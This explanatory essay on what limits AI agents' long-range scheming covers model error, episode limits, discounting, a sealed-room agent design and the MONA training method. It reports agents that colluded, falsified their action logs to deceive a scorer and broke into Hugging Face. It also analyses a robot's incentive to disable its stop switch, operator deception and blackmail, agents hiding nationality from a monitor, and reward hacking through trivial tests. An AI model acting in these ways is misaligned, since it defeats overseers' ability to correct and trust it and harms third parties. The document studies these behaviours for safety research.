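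But an agent can do damage by acting on a plan that doesn't work. If the warehouse robot wrongly predicts that the aisle behind the glassware is clear, it will break the glass, meet a wall of boxes and have to turn back, earning nothing from the damage. The model can learn from this failure in a simulator or in a real warehouse, but only the simulator replaces the broken glass.

The protection also shrinks as the agent learns. Once the robot has pushed past a crate and earned a reward sooner, its policy network will make pushing more likely, and its model will have real examples to learn from. In Go, MuZero planned as well with its learned model as with a perfect simulator, so model error did little to limit its search. An agent can also carry out a long plan without simulating all of it, because a critic or behaviour copied from humans can extend its actions well beyond what its model predicts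 accurately, as they did for Dreamer 4.

Model error is therefore a reason not to expect far-reaching schemes from existing MuZero-like agents, but designers cannot rely on it for safety. It limits useful plans along with harmful ones, so anyone who wants a more capable agent will try to remove it.

### The Hugging Face incident

In the most serious case so far, in July 2026, language-model agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 computer-security tasks. In each task, an agent had to break into a piece of test software and retrieve a code, called a flag, to prove it had succeeded. The instructions allowed the agent to use only one specified weakness in the software and warned that any other method would fail.

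OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated what happened. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which peaked on 11 July. According to OpenAI, they gained control of some of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

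Many of the agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30–40% of its programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, and that some turned to riskier methods the longer they reasoned.

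*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary by one of the investigators (Greenblatt, 2026), reports that within four hours the agents had developed a way to produce the flag for any task without doing the task. They did not simply submit these flags. Some had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would also check how the agents had obtained them. Hundreds of agents then worked for days on ways to deceive this scorer, including falsifying the records of their own actions, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that work.

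The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. OpenAI reports that the attack didn't improve their scores. The agents were mistaken about the test rather than the physics of a game, but like the robot that went through the glassware, they did real damage and gained nothing.

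### What the agents were after

METR concluded that the agents looking through Hugging Face's datasets were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Many were already confident that their tasks had no solution, and they hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs would show them how to make a false result look genuine. Earlier accounts, including a late July report in Fortune (2026), had described the agents as looking for solutions that would let them pass the test.

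METR also had AI agents label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one reason:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
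| Restoring or replacing the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These figures can't establish which motive was stronger, because at least 86 agents must have had both of the first two labels and METR did not have time to check the labels closely. METR's conclusion is more convincing because it also fits the order of events, since the agents produced flags first and then worked to make them look legitimate. In both accounts, the agents were trying to pass a test, not to harm Hugging Face.

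The behaviour in the third row of the table resembles the instrumental goals that theorists have predicted. Two-thirds of these agents showed an interest in infrastructure or access that could serve many purposes. But the agents shared a task and were exchanging advice, so this is weaker evidence of convergence than the same behaviour would be in agents with unrelated goals.

METR's evidence about motives comes from the reasoning the agents wrote before acting, which may not reveal everything that influenced them. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read most of this material, and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training.

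### What this case says about planners

These agents are built differently from MuZero and Dreamer. A language model doesn't usually have a separate network for predicting the next state and reward, or search a tree of imagined futures before it acts. Any planning an observer can see is in the text the model writes. The incident therefore doesn't show whether a MuZero-like planner with a task reward would behave the same way.

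The attack shows that agents can understand a limit and still cross it. According to METR, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, yet over 90% of the 533 that had already been on the message board for at least four hours soon joined it. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated because it had no permission to harm a real company, then carried on after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some agents refused outright and called the attack unethical. An agent that cared only about its score would have had no reason to refuse on those grounds.

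OpenAI's review of the training gives some support to Byrnes's suspicion that reinforcement learning makes language models more ruthless. During one training run that contributed to the internal model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code and tested the limits of their tools. The training reinforced this behaviour. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software obtained the original through a flaw in the testing system, copied it and received a high reward.

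However, the reward was only one of several causes. OpenAI also trained its models to cooperate on some tasks, and it thinks this led them to cooperate where they were not supposed to. The evaluation also lacked protections that OpenAI uses in its public products. In a test OpenAI created after the incident, models became over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure, without any retraining, when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software.

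The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents involving agents from all the major AI companies. A count of incidents doesn't give the risk in any one run, because companies run agents an enormous number of times and may overlook some of what the agents do.

### Agents that gave up their own runs

Simple self-preservation doesn't explain some of the agents' behaviour. Some agents volunteered for experiments to learn about the scorer or test ways of deceiving it, even though they risked failing their own tasks or ending their runs early. An agent that tried only to maximise its own score would refuse if it had even a 1% chance of passing, because the experiment would risk that chance and only the other agents would benefit from the knowledge.

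Many of the volunteers had little to lose, because they were near the end of their computing budgets or believed the scorer would disqualify them for having seen a flag they obtained by cheating. But METR also found an agent with a very large budget left that agreed to end its run after others pressed it to, reasoning that its own prospects were probably close to zero anyway. Another agent prepared an experiment on the scorer but removed it minutes before submitting its answer, because it estimated that the risk to its own task outweighed the likely benefit.

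In the experiments that worked, information about the scorer reached the message board after the agent that set them up had stopped running. A limit on each run therefore did not confine the effects of an agent's actions to that run, or stop other agents from using the results.

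## What episode limits and discounting bound

A time limit on an agent's run restrains the agent more if its objective ends when the run does. Whether the objective ends then depends on which of several horizons the designer has shortened.

### Four horizons

The designers of an agent like MuZero or Dreamer choose at least three horizons: the number of steps it simulates (its *search or rollout depth*), its effective horizon of roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, and the length of an episode. A fourth horizon is how far into the future the agent's own aims extend.

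| Horizon | MuZero on Atari | DreamerV3 in Minecraft | Warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search or rollout depth | at most 50 steps | about 15 steps | a few steps |
| Effective horizon | 333 steps | 333 steps | 333 steps |
| Episode length | up to 27,000 steps | up to 36,000 steps | 28,800 steps |
| Reach of the agent's aims | no setting | no setting | no setting |

Schrittwieser and colleagues capped Atari episodes at 30 minutes, or 108,000 frames, with one decision every four frames.

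No setting controls the last row. An exact planner's aims extend as far ahead as its objective does. A trained network is harder to predict, because short training episodes do not guarantee that its aims end with the episode.

### A robot that can disable its stop switch

Suppose the warehouse robot earns 1 for every step it works, and a supervisor has arranged to stop it at step 50. The robot can disable the stop, but this takes its first 5 steps, during which it earns nothing.

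First, let the episode end at step $H$, with no discounting and no reward afterwards. If the robot leaves the switch alone, it earns at most 50. If it disables the switch, it earns $H - 5$. Disabling pays only if

$$H - 5 > 50, \quad \text{that is, if } H > 55$$

Now remove the end of the episode and discount instead. Leaving the switch alone is worth the first 50 terms of an endless stream, and disabling it is worth the whole stream without the first 5:

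$$\text{leave} = \frac{1-\gamma^{50}}{1-\gamma} \qquad \text{disable} = \frac{\gamma^5}{1-\gamma}$$

Disabling pays when

$$\gamma^{50} > 1-\gamma^5$$

which is true from a $\gamma$ of about 0.965.

| γ | Effective horizon | Leave the switch | Disable it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 9.9 | 5.9 |
| 0.95 | 20 steps | 18.5 | 15.5 |
| 0.965 | 29 steps | 23.8 | 23.9 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 39.5 | 95.1 |
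| 0.997 | 333 steps | 46.5 | 328.4 |

At the exact threshold, the effective horizon is only about 28 steps, although the stop is 50 steps away. The stop would cut off an endless stream of reward. Even with this discounting, about a sixth of the stream's value lies beyond step 50, which is about as much as the first 5 steps are worth.

If the robot can choose when to disable the switch, an even shorter horizon is enough, because the stop is discounted less as it gets closer. The robot can work until step 45 and use the last 5 steps before the stop to disable the switch. At step 45, leaving the switch alone is worth $(1-\gamma^5)/(1-\gamma)$ and disabling it is still worth $\gamma^5/(1-\gamma)$, so disabling is worth more when $\gamma^5 > \tfrac12$. This requires $\gamma$ above about 0.871, which corresponds to an effective horizon of just under 8 steps.

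Waiting makes no difference to the robot with a fixed episode end. It loses 5 steps of work no matter when it disables the switch, so $H$ must still be more than 55. In this example, a fixed end is a much firmer limit than a discount factor.

But an episode limit only helps if the episode ends soon after the robot is stopped. In an eight-hour shift of 28,800 steps, disabling the switch at the start would earn the robot 28,745 more reward than leaving it alone. A supervisor is most likely to need the switch in the middle of a shift, perhaps because the robot is heading for the glassware, when it still has hours of reward to lose.

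### Why a shallow search does not shorten the view

Limiting the robot to simulating 5 steps might seem to solve the problem, since the stop would be 45 steps beyond anything it could simulate. With $\gamma = 0.997$ and an accurate value function, its calculation would be:

| Plan | Reward in the 5 simulated steps | Discounted value of the state reached | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep working | 5.0 | 41.5 | 46.5 |
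| Disable the switch | 0 | 328.4 | 328.4 |

The value function adds the rewards that come after the search ends, as it did on the route through the glassware, so the totals match those for the whole future, even if the robot simulates only one step. Without the value function, the robot would compare 5.0 with 0 and keep working, but it would also count no reward for fetching a parcel more than 5 seconds from the dock.

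The value function has to learn that a disabled switch is worth so much. If the robot has never disabled one, either in reality or in simulation by its world model, its value estimate for that state is a guess based on similar states. A shallow search can therefore make it harder for the robot to discover the benefit of disabling the switch. Once the value function includes that benefit, a shallow search no longer protects the switch.

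### True ends and training timeouts

Researchers often reset an environment after a fixed time just to give the agent more varied experience. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this kind of time limit from one that is part of the task. The two call for different value targets at the final step:

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the task has truly ended} \\ r + \gamma V(s') & \text{if training has only timed out} \end{cases}$$

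For the robot that earns 1 per step with $\gamma = 0.997$, the first target is 1. The second is about 333, because it includes the rewards the robot would have earned if training had continued. Bootstrapping after a timeout in this way is called *partial-episode bootstrapping*, and under it only a true end removes the incentive to pursue later rewards.

In one experiment, Pardo and colleagues put agents in a small grid where reaching one corner earned a reward of 50, reaching another earned 20, and every move subtracted 1. Episodes lasted at most three steps. An agent that treated the limit as a true end, and could see how much time was left, went to the nearest goal if it could get there in time and otherwise stayed put. An agent that bootstrapped at the limit learned to head for the most rewarding goal, even from squares more than three steps away.

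They also trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop, in episodes of only 200 steps, or about a second and a half. With bootstrapping at the timeouts, the robot learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours, so the length of its training episodes was no guide to how long it would keep going. It may only have needed to stay upright for the next few hops, over and over, rather than plan two hours ahead.

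If a company reports that it trained a robot in eight-hour episodes, we still don't know whether the robot's objective ends after eight hours. That depends on the value target at the final step, and the code for the two cases may differ by one line.

The agent also has to be able to tell when the episode will end. Pardo and colleagues found that common benchmark tasks treated the time limit as a true end but didn't show the agent the remaining time. Such an agent can't predict when an episode will end, so it learns an average of the values before and after the limit. Adding the remaining time to the agent's observations significantly improved performance across 19 simulated control tasks.

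Agents with a learned world model have to learn when an episode ends in other ways. Dreamer relies on the continuation prediction that Hafner and colleagues built into its world model. MuZero's search can continue past the end of a game, so its network has to be trained to predict that nothing more happens there. If either model predicted the end too late, the planner would count rewards that the agent would never receive.

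### What happens just before a deadline

An agent can become more reckless as a true end to the episode approaches. Pardo and colleagues show this with a car stuck behind a slow queue. At each step, the car can wait or overtake. Waiting gives it a 50% chance of moving forward one place. Overtaking gives it an 80% chance of moving forward and a 10% chance of a crash that ends the episode. The car is rewarded only for reaching the exit.

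Suppose the car is one place from the exit. With one step left, overtaking succeeds with probability 0.8 and waiting with probability 0.5, so the car should overtake. With two steps left, it does better to wait first and overtake only if it has to:

$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.90 \qquad \text{against} \qquad 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.88$$

The danger of overtaking is the same in both cases. What changes is that the car no longer has a second chance to lose.

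For most of the shift, the warehouse robot's 40-second route through the glassware is worth 0.052 more than the 60-second route around it. With 50 seconds left, the robot can't finish the longer route, so the shorter one is worth 0.887 more. A penalty of 0.1 for broken glass would keep the robot out of the glassware for most of the shift, but not with 50 seconds left.

Pardo and colleagues' simplest example has the same structure. An agent can stay where it is for no reward, or jump into a trap, which earns 1 for the jump and then −1 at every later step. An agent that knows the time limit waits until the last step and jumps. Their hopping robot behaved similarly when they made the time limit a true end to the task. Just before time ran out, it threw itself forward to gain distance and fell. The fall doesn't matter in a simulator, but staff in a real warehouse would have to pick the robot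 up.

### The boxed myopic agent

The strongest case for episode limits combines episodes that truly end with a sealed room. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) describe an idealised agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). They call it "unambitious" because, under their assumptions, it eventually has no incentive to gain power in the outside world.

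BoMAI runs on a computer in a room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. No information can leave the room while the door is closed. If the operator presses the door button, the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining step gets a reward of 0. The next episode starts only when an operator returns and begins it.

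BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise the expected reward in the current episode $i$, which lasts $m$ steps:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=0}^{m-1} r_{(i,j)}\right]$$

This sum excludes the reward from the next episode, and BoMAI does not bootstrap from it. Any plan to gain power outside must wait until the door opens, and by then the operator has already given all the rewards that BoMAI is trying to maximise. The plan can't increase those rewards, so BoMAI has no reason to attempt it.

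The episode limit makes later rewards irrelevant, but the argument also depends on the room, which prevents BoMAI from using the outside world to obtain rewards within the episode. If the same agent had an internet connection and a day-long episode, it might take control of its reward partway through the day and collect the maximum for the remaining hours.

Cohen and colleagues describe a room that they think a nation or a large company could afford. The operator sits in a glass box surrounded by layers of near-vacuum and concrete, with a metal cage to block radio signals, and types by interrupting laser beams. If the pressure in a vacuum layer rises, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the installation. These precautions are more reasonable than they sound, because OpenAI also meant to isolate its agents during the ExploitGym tests, and the agents got out through software.

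### What the theorem proves

The argument about the room shows that outside power would not help BoMAI, but BoMAI must also believe this, and it learns its world model from experience. Cohen and colleagues point out that it might learn a mistaken model in which its reward is whatever number is stored in the computer's memory, rather than the number the operator typed. It might then try to persuade the operator to start some process outside the room that would later change the stored number. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this model fits all of BoMAI's experience as well as the correct one does.

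Their solution is to favour models that need little memory during an episode. An accurate model can treat the outside world as frozen while the door is closed and calculate the changes afterwards, whereas a model in which outside events affect the current rewards has to keep track of those events as it goes. BoMAI therefore gives each model an initial weight that shrinks with $\ell$, the number of memory cells it can use during an episode:

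$$w \propto \beta^{\ell}, \qquad 0 < \beta < 1$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, a model that needs 20 extra cells starts with about a millionth of the weight, other things being equal.

The safety result depends on two main assumptions. One is that the true environment is among the models BoMAI considers. The other is that any sufficiently accurate model that is not "benign" needs more memory than the true one. In a *benign* model, the current episode's rewards do not depend on any outside events that BoMAI's actions have caused during the episode. Cohen and colleagues also assume that nobody has tampered with the computer. They then prove that

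$$\lim_{\beta \to 0} P\big[\text{from some episode on, BoMAI always uses a benign model}\big] = 1$$

The proof has three steps. With enough experience, BoMAI's chosen model accurately predicts the results of its own behaviour. If the memory penalty is severe enough, the chosen model will probably eventually need no more memory than the true model. By the second assumption, an accurate model that isn't benign would need more memory than that, so in that case the chosen model must be benign.

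Another result shows that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who takes over for some episodes to show it what to do. BoMAI calls on the mentor less often as it has less to learn. Together, the results show that an agent can be capable and still have no use for outside power, which makes BoMAI an exception to the usual argument that capable agents seek power.

The theorem does not establish when BoMAI becomes safe. For the early period, Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal argument: BoMAI should quickly learn that an open door means no more reward, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. In Cohen's online discussion of an earlier version, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), a commenter objected that safety in the limit is easier to prove than it sounds if nothing irreversible can go wrong first. The agent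 gives a model less weight each time it predicts wrongly, so the model can mislead the agent only a finite number of times, but once could be enough to cause irreversible harm. Cohen replied that his proof did not rely on the agent trying dangerous actions and learning from the results. That is an advantage, but it doesn't guarantee that the early episodes are safe.

The evidence for the memory assumption is thin. Cohen and colleagues compared ten simulated control tasks and found that successful agents tended to use wider neural networks for tasks with more variables. The networks ranged from 8 units for a pendulum to 1,600 for a difficult walking task. But an easier version of the walking task had the same number of variables and needed only 400 units, so the width needed also depended on difficulty. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic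 Information Theory*, changed how BoMAI weights its models but kept the theorem and the same ten tasks. They present the comparison as preliminary.

BoMAI is also impossible to build as described, because it would have to simulate the whole world under many models. Cohen suggests that a practical version might use a tree search like MuZero's, and says someone would have to check whether the approximation made it unsafe. If that search used a value function, for example, the designers would have to make sure its estimates excluded any reward after the door opens, which is when the episode ends.

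### Harm before the episode ends

Neither the sealed room nor the deadline protects the operator, who is inside the room and supplies the reward. BoMAI has an incentive to give convincing answers, which need to be correct only if the operator can recognize wrong ones.

Wei Dai, a participant in the online discussion, gave an example in which the operator asks whether some symptoms need emergency treatment, and the correct answer is yes. If BoMAI says so at the first of 100 steps, the operator leaves and BoMAI loses up to 99 steps of reward, so it does better to say no. As with the stop switch, opening the door ends the reward, which gives BoMAI a reason to keep it closed. BoMAI can't disable the button that opens the door, but its answers can affect whether the operator presses it.

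Cohen accepted that the operator must be able to judge the task without leaving the room. He and his co-authors consider deception in the box manageable, because people can discover a bad answer later and try again with better-informed operators. They think blackmail is more serious. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gave it a high reward. But it could act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by going home and doing nothing. This defense depends on the operator still thinking clearly after the conversation.

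Cohen also suggested dividing the room so that a second operator could watch the first for signs of hypnosis and end the episode. A commenter replied that repeatedly blocking one kind of manipulation and trying again makes the agent more likely to eventually find a catastrophic kind. If each new design had a 2% chance of this, the chance of it happening at least once in 20 designs would be about 33%.

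### Harm that remains afterwards

If an episode truly ends, the agent has no incentive to cause lasting changes for the sake of rewards after the end. For example, suppose a robot can make 10 deliveries a minute if it breaks a vase in its path and 6 if it goes around the vase. Breaking the vase gains it 4 deliveries in a one-minute episode and 5,760 in a day-long one. The shorter episode reduces the incentive to break the vase, but the vase would stay broken just as long.

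Dai raised a similar worry that BoMAI might persuade the operator of a harmful set of ideas, which the operator would then spread outside. BoMAI's objective would neither reward nor penalise this spread. Cohen thought such a disaster unlikely, because surprising outcomes usually need something to be optimising for them.

That is a reasonable starting point, but a system can cause side effects without trying to, as the warehouse robot does when it breaks the glass. The disagreement is about whether the most effective ways of pleasing an operator are likely to have serious effects outside. The proof covers only BoMAI's incentives, so it doesn't settle this. BoMAI is also meant to have some outside effects, since it would be useless if nobody acted on its answers.

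If the episode truly ends at closing time, the robot would ignore a penalty for damage the manager finds when inspecting the floor the next morning, because its score for the day would already be final. The manager could extend the episode until after the inspection, but the robot would then have a reason to interfere with the inspection or with anyone who might stop it beforehand. An immediate penalty for breakage avoids this problem, if the designer knows what to penalise and has a sensor that can detect it.

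### Schemes that fit within the limit

An episode limit rules out schemes that take too long to pay off. Suppose the robot could spend $k$ steps gaining control of something that would multiply its rate of reward by $M$. Without discounting, this pays when

$$M(H-k) > H, \quad \text{that is, when } k < H\left(1 - \frac{1}{M}\right)$$

In an eight-hour shift, a scheme that doubles the rate of reward increases the total reward if it takes less than four hours to set up, and one that multiplies the rate by ten does so if it takes less than 7.2 hours. A more capable agent would complete the same scheme faster, so a limit that was short enough for one version might be too long for the next. The agents in the Hugging Face incident needed only four hours to find a way round their tasks.

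Even a very short episode limit won't prevent a harmful action that takes only one step, if that action raises the agent's reward before the episode ends. A robot that controls the sprinklers, for example, could flood the warehouse in one step. Besides limiting the episode's length or the agent's speed, designers would need to restrict what the agent can do. Cohen and colleagues do this with a room in which BoMAI can only display text to one person, who can't carry out any of its suggestions until the episode is over.

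The same weakness affects other proposals for safe AI. In *debate*, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question and a human judge rewards the winner. Cohen told the commenter that debate was not safe in his sense, because a debater could gain by getting the judge to create another AI that would take over and settle the debate in that debater's favour. They considered putting the debaters and the judge in a sealed room and ending the debate when the door opened.

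### Tasks that take too long

With many useful tasks, people can't tell whether they have succeeded until months later. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that BoMAI would produce answers that look good to a human rather than ones that are good. People who relied on it would fall behind others whose AI advisers had fewer restrictions.

Cohen's main reply was to spread long projects over many episodes. A cancer researcher could ask BoMAI for a research proposal, leave to test it, and return with a better understanding of what had gone wrong. BoMAI would then have to convince a more expert judge. It would still be optimising for a good impression in each episode, but false proposals might become harder to make convincing than true ones. For some tasks, a machine could replace the human judge. It could make a protein BoMAI had designed, measure what the protein did and set the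 reward accordingly. This would test the answer itself, but the laboratory would also have to be inside the sealed room.

Dividing a project this way leaves long-term planning to people, because BoMAI gains nothing by making the next episode go well. The warehouse robot has the same limitation. If its objective truly ends at closing time, it has no reason to recharge its battery in the last few minutes or clear the aisle for the morning shift. The manager could add a reward for each chore and still end the objective at closing time, but would have to list every chore. Bootstrapping from the next day's value would cover them all with a small code change, but it would also give the robot a reason to resist being switched off for the night.

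## Training that optimises only the next step

An episode limit still lets an agent plan for the rest of the episode. *Myopic training* goes further and credits each action only with immediate or near-term reward. In its pure form, the discount factor γ is 0 and the agent learns to choose

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a\; r(s_i, a)$$

However much an action would help or harm later on, it doesn't affect this choice.

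### Why a discount factor of zero fails

With γ = 0, the warehouse robot can't learn its job. When it is holding a parcel 60 seconds from the dock, driving earns 0, the same as waiting, so training doesn't favour setting off. Only the last second of the trip earns a reward, when the scanner registers the parcel. If the reward also subtracted 0.001 for each second of driving, to account for electricity, the robot would learn to stand still, and it would never charge its battery.

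An agent trained to optimise only the next step can still behave sensibly over longer periods if it has learned useful habits. Language models, for example, first learn to predict text one fragment at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs. But an agent that has to learn a new task through its rewards needs some signal of which preparations are worthwhile.

### An overseer's forecast in place of later rewards

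Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose that an overseer should do this. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and its authors developed it at Google DeepMind. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy that maximises the reward now plus the expected rewards later:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[\, r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-i} r_T \,\big]$$

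Here $T$ is the last step of the episode. MONA keeps the reward now and replaces all the later terms with a single number:

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a\; \big[\, r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a) \,\big]$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the *approval*, the overseer's forecast of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a model trained on people's judgements, or a research team. But the approval must not depend on seeing what the action led to.

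Suppose a mirror beside the scanner would make every parcel count twice. With γ = 0.997 per second and one delivery a minute, the robot's return without the mirror is about 5.1. If it first spent ten seconds putting up the mirror, its return would be $0.997^{10} \times 10.1 \approx 9.8$, so ordinary training favours the mirror. Under MONA, the double counting comes too late to reward the robot for putting the mirror up. A foreman would probably approve of the robot handling a mirror less than fetching a parcel, even if he didn't know what the mirror was for.

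Farquhar and colleagues call this *multi-step reward hacking*, where an undesired strategy earns a high return only by combining two or more steps, none of which is enough alone. In *single-step reward hacking*, one undesired action earns a high reward by itself. MONA is meant to prevent only the multi-step kind.

The robot will go round the glassware if the foreman foresees the breakage and gives the short route a low approval. If he thinks only about delivery times, he will rate the short route higher, as the reward code did. MONA can therefore protect things that nobody wrote into the reward, but only if the overseer takes them into account.

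### What the agent has an incentive to control

The theory behind MONA uses a *causal influence diagram*, which shows an agent's action, the states of the world and the rewards, and uses arrows to mark direct effects. An agent has a *control incentive* on something in the diagram if it could get more reward by controlling that thing directly. Tom Everitt and colleagues showed earlier that a diagram with one decision allows a control incentive on $X$ exactly when a path of arrows runs from the action through $X$ to a reward the agent is optimising.

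Under ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run through every later state:

$$a_i \rightarrow s_i \rightarrow s_{i+1} \rightarrow \dots \rightarrow s_j \rightarrow r_j$$

In this diagram, the action $a_i$ immediately affects the state $s_i$, so an ordinary agent has a control incentive on all states and rewards from step $i$ to the end. MONA considers only the rewards $r^I_i$ and $r^A_i$ when choosing $a_i$, so no path through a later state leads to a reward that affects the choice. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that a MONA agent has a control incentive on $s_i$, $r^I_i$ and $r^A_i$, but not on any later state or reward.

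The robot would have no incentive to tamper with the scanner to benefit future deliveries. But it would have an incentive to make the foreman think well of what it is doing now, and the MONA paper acknowledges that a MONA agent could gain by manipulating its overseer in this way.

The theorem also depends on the arrows in the diagram. If the foreman waited to see the results before approving, an arrow would run from later states to $r^A_i$, and the incentive to control those states would return. The theorem is about what training rewards, so it doesn't guarantee that a trained agent will never carry out a multi-step hack. The agent might take the first step by accident, because it looked good for other reasons, or it might have a goal that training never encouraged.

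### Tests that are too easy

In the first of three experiments, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash read a programming problem, wrote ten tests for a solution, and then wrote the solution. Another copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but was not instructed to consider how much of the problem they covered. The code's score was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus 0.002 per character. Because the model was already good at such problems, the researchers left room for improvement by telling it that it was a "bad programmer" who should write an incorrect solution. They trained ten agents with each method, using 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation.

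Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA used the same rewards, but only ordinary reinforcement learning passed the score for the code back to the test-writing step.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agents were writing one trivial test and repeating it ten times. For a problem that asked for a sorted list, the test used a list that was already in order, so the code could return its input unchanged. Leaving out the call to Python's sorting function also saved eight characters, which added 0.016 to the reward. Later in training, the agents wrote code that returned a constant. They scored well on their own tests but badly on good tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA agents earned less of the measured reward but did better on the held-back tests.

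The weights help to explain the difference, because the test score counted only a tenth as much as the code score. If trivial tests lowered the test score from 1 to 0.8 but raised the share of tests the code passed from 70% to 100%, an ordinary agent would lose 0.02 and gain 0.3. Under MONA, the reward for the test-writing step would include only the 0.02 loss.

In a podcast interview, Filan (2025) asked David Lindner, who co-wrote the MONA paper, why MONA agents didn't also write trivial tests, which are correct and should score just as highly. Lindner thought the main reason was probably that the scoring model gave slightly higher scores to more thorough tests, although nobody had instructed it to. He considers this realistic because a human overseer would also find ten copies of one test odd. His team had not run the experiment with scores based only on correctness. That version might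 have been harder for MONA, since trivial tests are the easiest to get right and both kinds of agent made mistakes in their harder tests.

A model could also hack the code-writing step by writing a separate rule for each test input that returns the expected answer. MONA can't prevent this kind of single-step hack. Lindner told Filan that the length penalty was there to stop it. Ten such rules of 40 characters each would incur a penalty of 0.8.

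### A hidden signal in a loan application

In the second experiment, the same language model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor, another copy of the model, penalised any hint of the applicant's nationality in the summary. The applications were artificial. The right answer always matched nationality (accept if Welsh, reject if English), but it matched the applicant's finances, meaning whether income exceeded expenses, only 70% of the time. Each decision earned +1 if it was right and −1 if it was wrong, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most

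$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4$$

The ordinary agents scored well above this, while the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The agents had learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary. One summary described a Welsh teacher's finances as healthy, with expenses only $355 below an income of $61,468. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the summary warned that she had very little money left over. The MONA agents scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made little difference to their performance. Farquhar and colleagues repeated the training five times with each method.

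The researchers think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began. In one run, they accidentally reversed the monitor's score, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary agent still hid the information. This suggests that the monitor did not teach the agents to hide it.

The hidden signal also changed during training. At first, the ordinary agents' summaries would have swayed an untrained copy of the model almost as much as they swayed the agents themselves, since a gloomy summary makes most readers more likely to refuse a loan. Later, the agents became better than the untrained copy at reading their own summaries. Only this later strategy depended on the two steps learning to work together.

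### A camera that the agent can block

The third experiment used a simple grid world, usually four squares by four, in which an agent has to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push both boxes into the hole. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each step. Since an episode lasts at most 50 steps, the agent always gets at least 1.5 in total for two boxes and less than 1 for one.

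Farquhar and colleagues used value iteration, which calculates the best action over a chosen number of steps. An agent that looked one step ahead and received approval pushed in a single box, as intended. As the researchers increased the number of steps, the agent became more likely to block the camera.

For the approval, they first calculated how an agent should behave if the second box gave a reward of −1 instead of 1, and then used the value of each state under that behaviour. The overseer therefore already knew how to do the task properly. Adding more random noise to the approval made a one-step agent less reliable, but even with a lot of noise they could find a horizon at which the agent did the task well without blocking the camera. Random noise is a fairly mild test, however, because a real overseer's mistakes might consistently favour the same bad plan.

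Without any approval, the agent could not do the task unless it had a longer horizon, and the same would be true of the robot with γ = 0. It was also less likely to block the camera than an agent with very noisy approval. This suggests that, in this experiment, the short horizon protected against blocking the camera, while approval enabled the agent to do the task.

A neural network gave similar results. When the researchers started with a network that always blocked the camera, training with MONA removed that behaviour in about as many steps as learning the task from scratch. This is evidence that MONA doesn't work only by keeping the agent from discovering the trick. The agent could also look further ahead without cheating when blocking the camera took more boxes, but in practice designers wouldn't know how many steps a hack required.

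The researchers designed these environments to contain a tempting hack, but ordinary training did not lead agents to one in every environment where they expected it. In a fourth environment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions and could have earned more by taking turns to win at low prices. Under ordinary training, the agents tried several ways of doing this, including secret signals in their opening bids, but always went back to bidding against each other, as they did under MONA. The researchers consider this result inconclusive.

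### When approval depends on what happens

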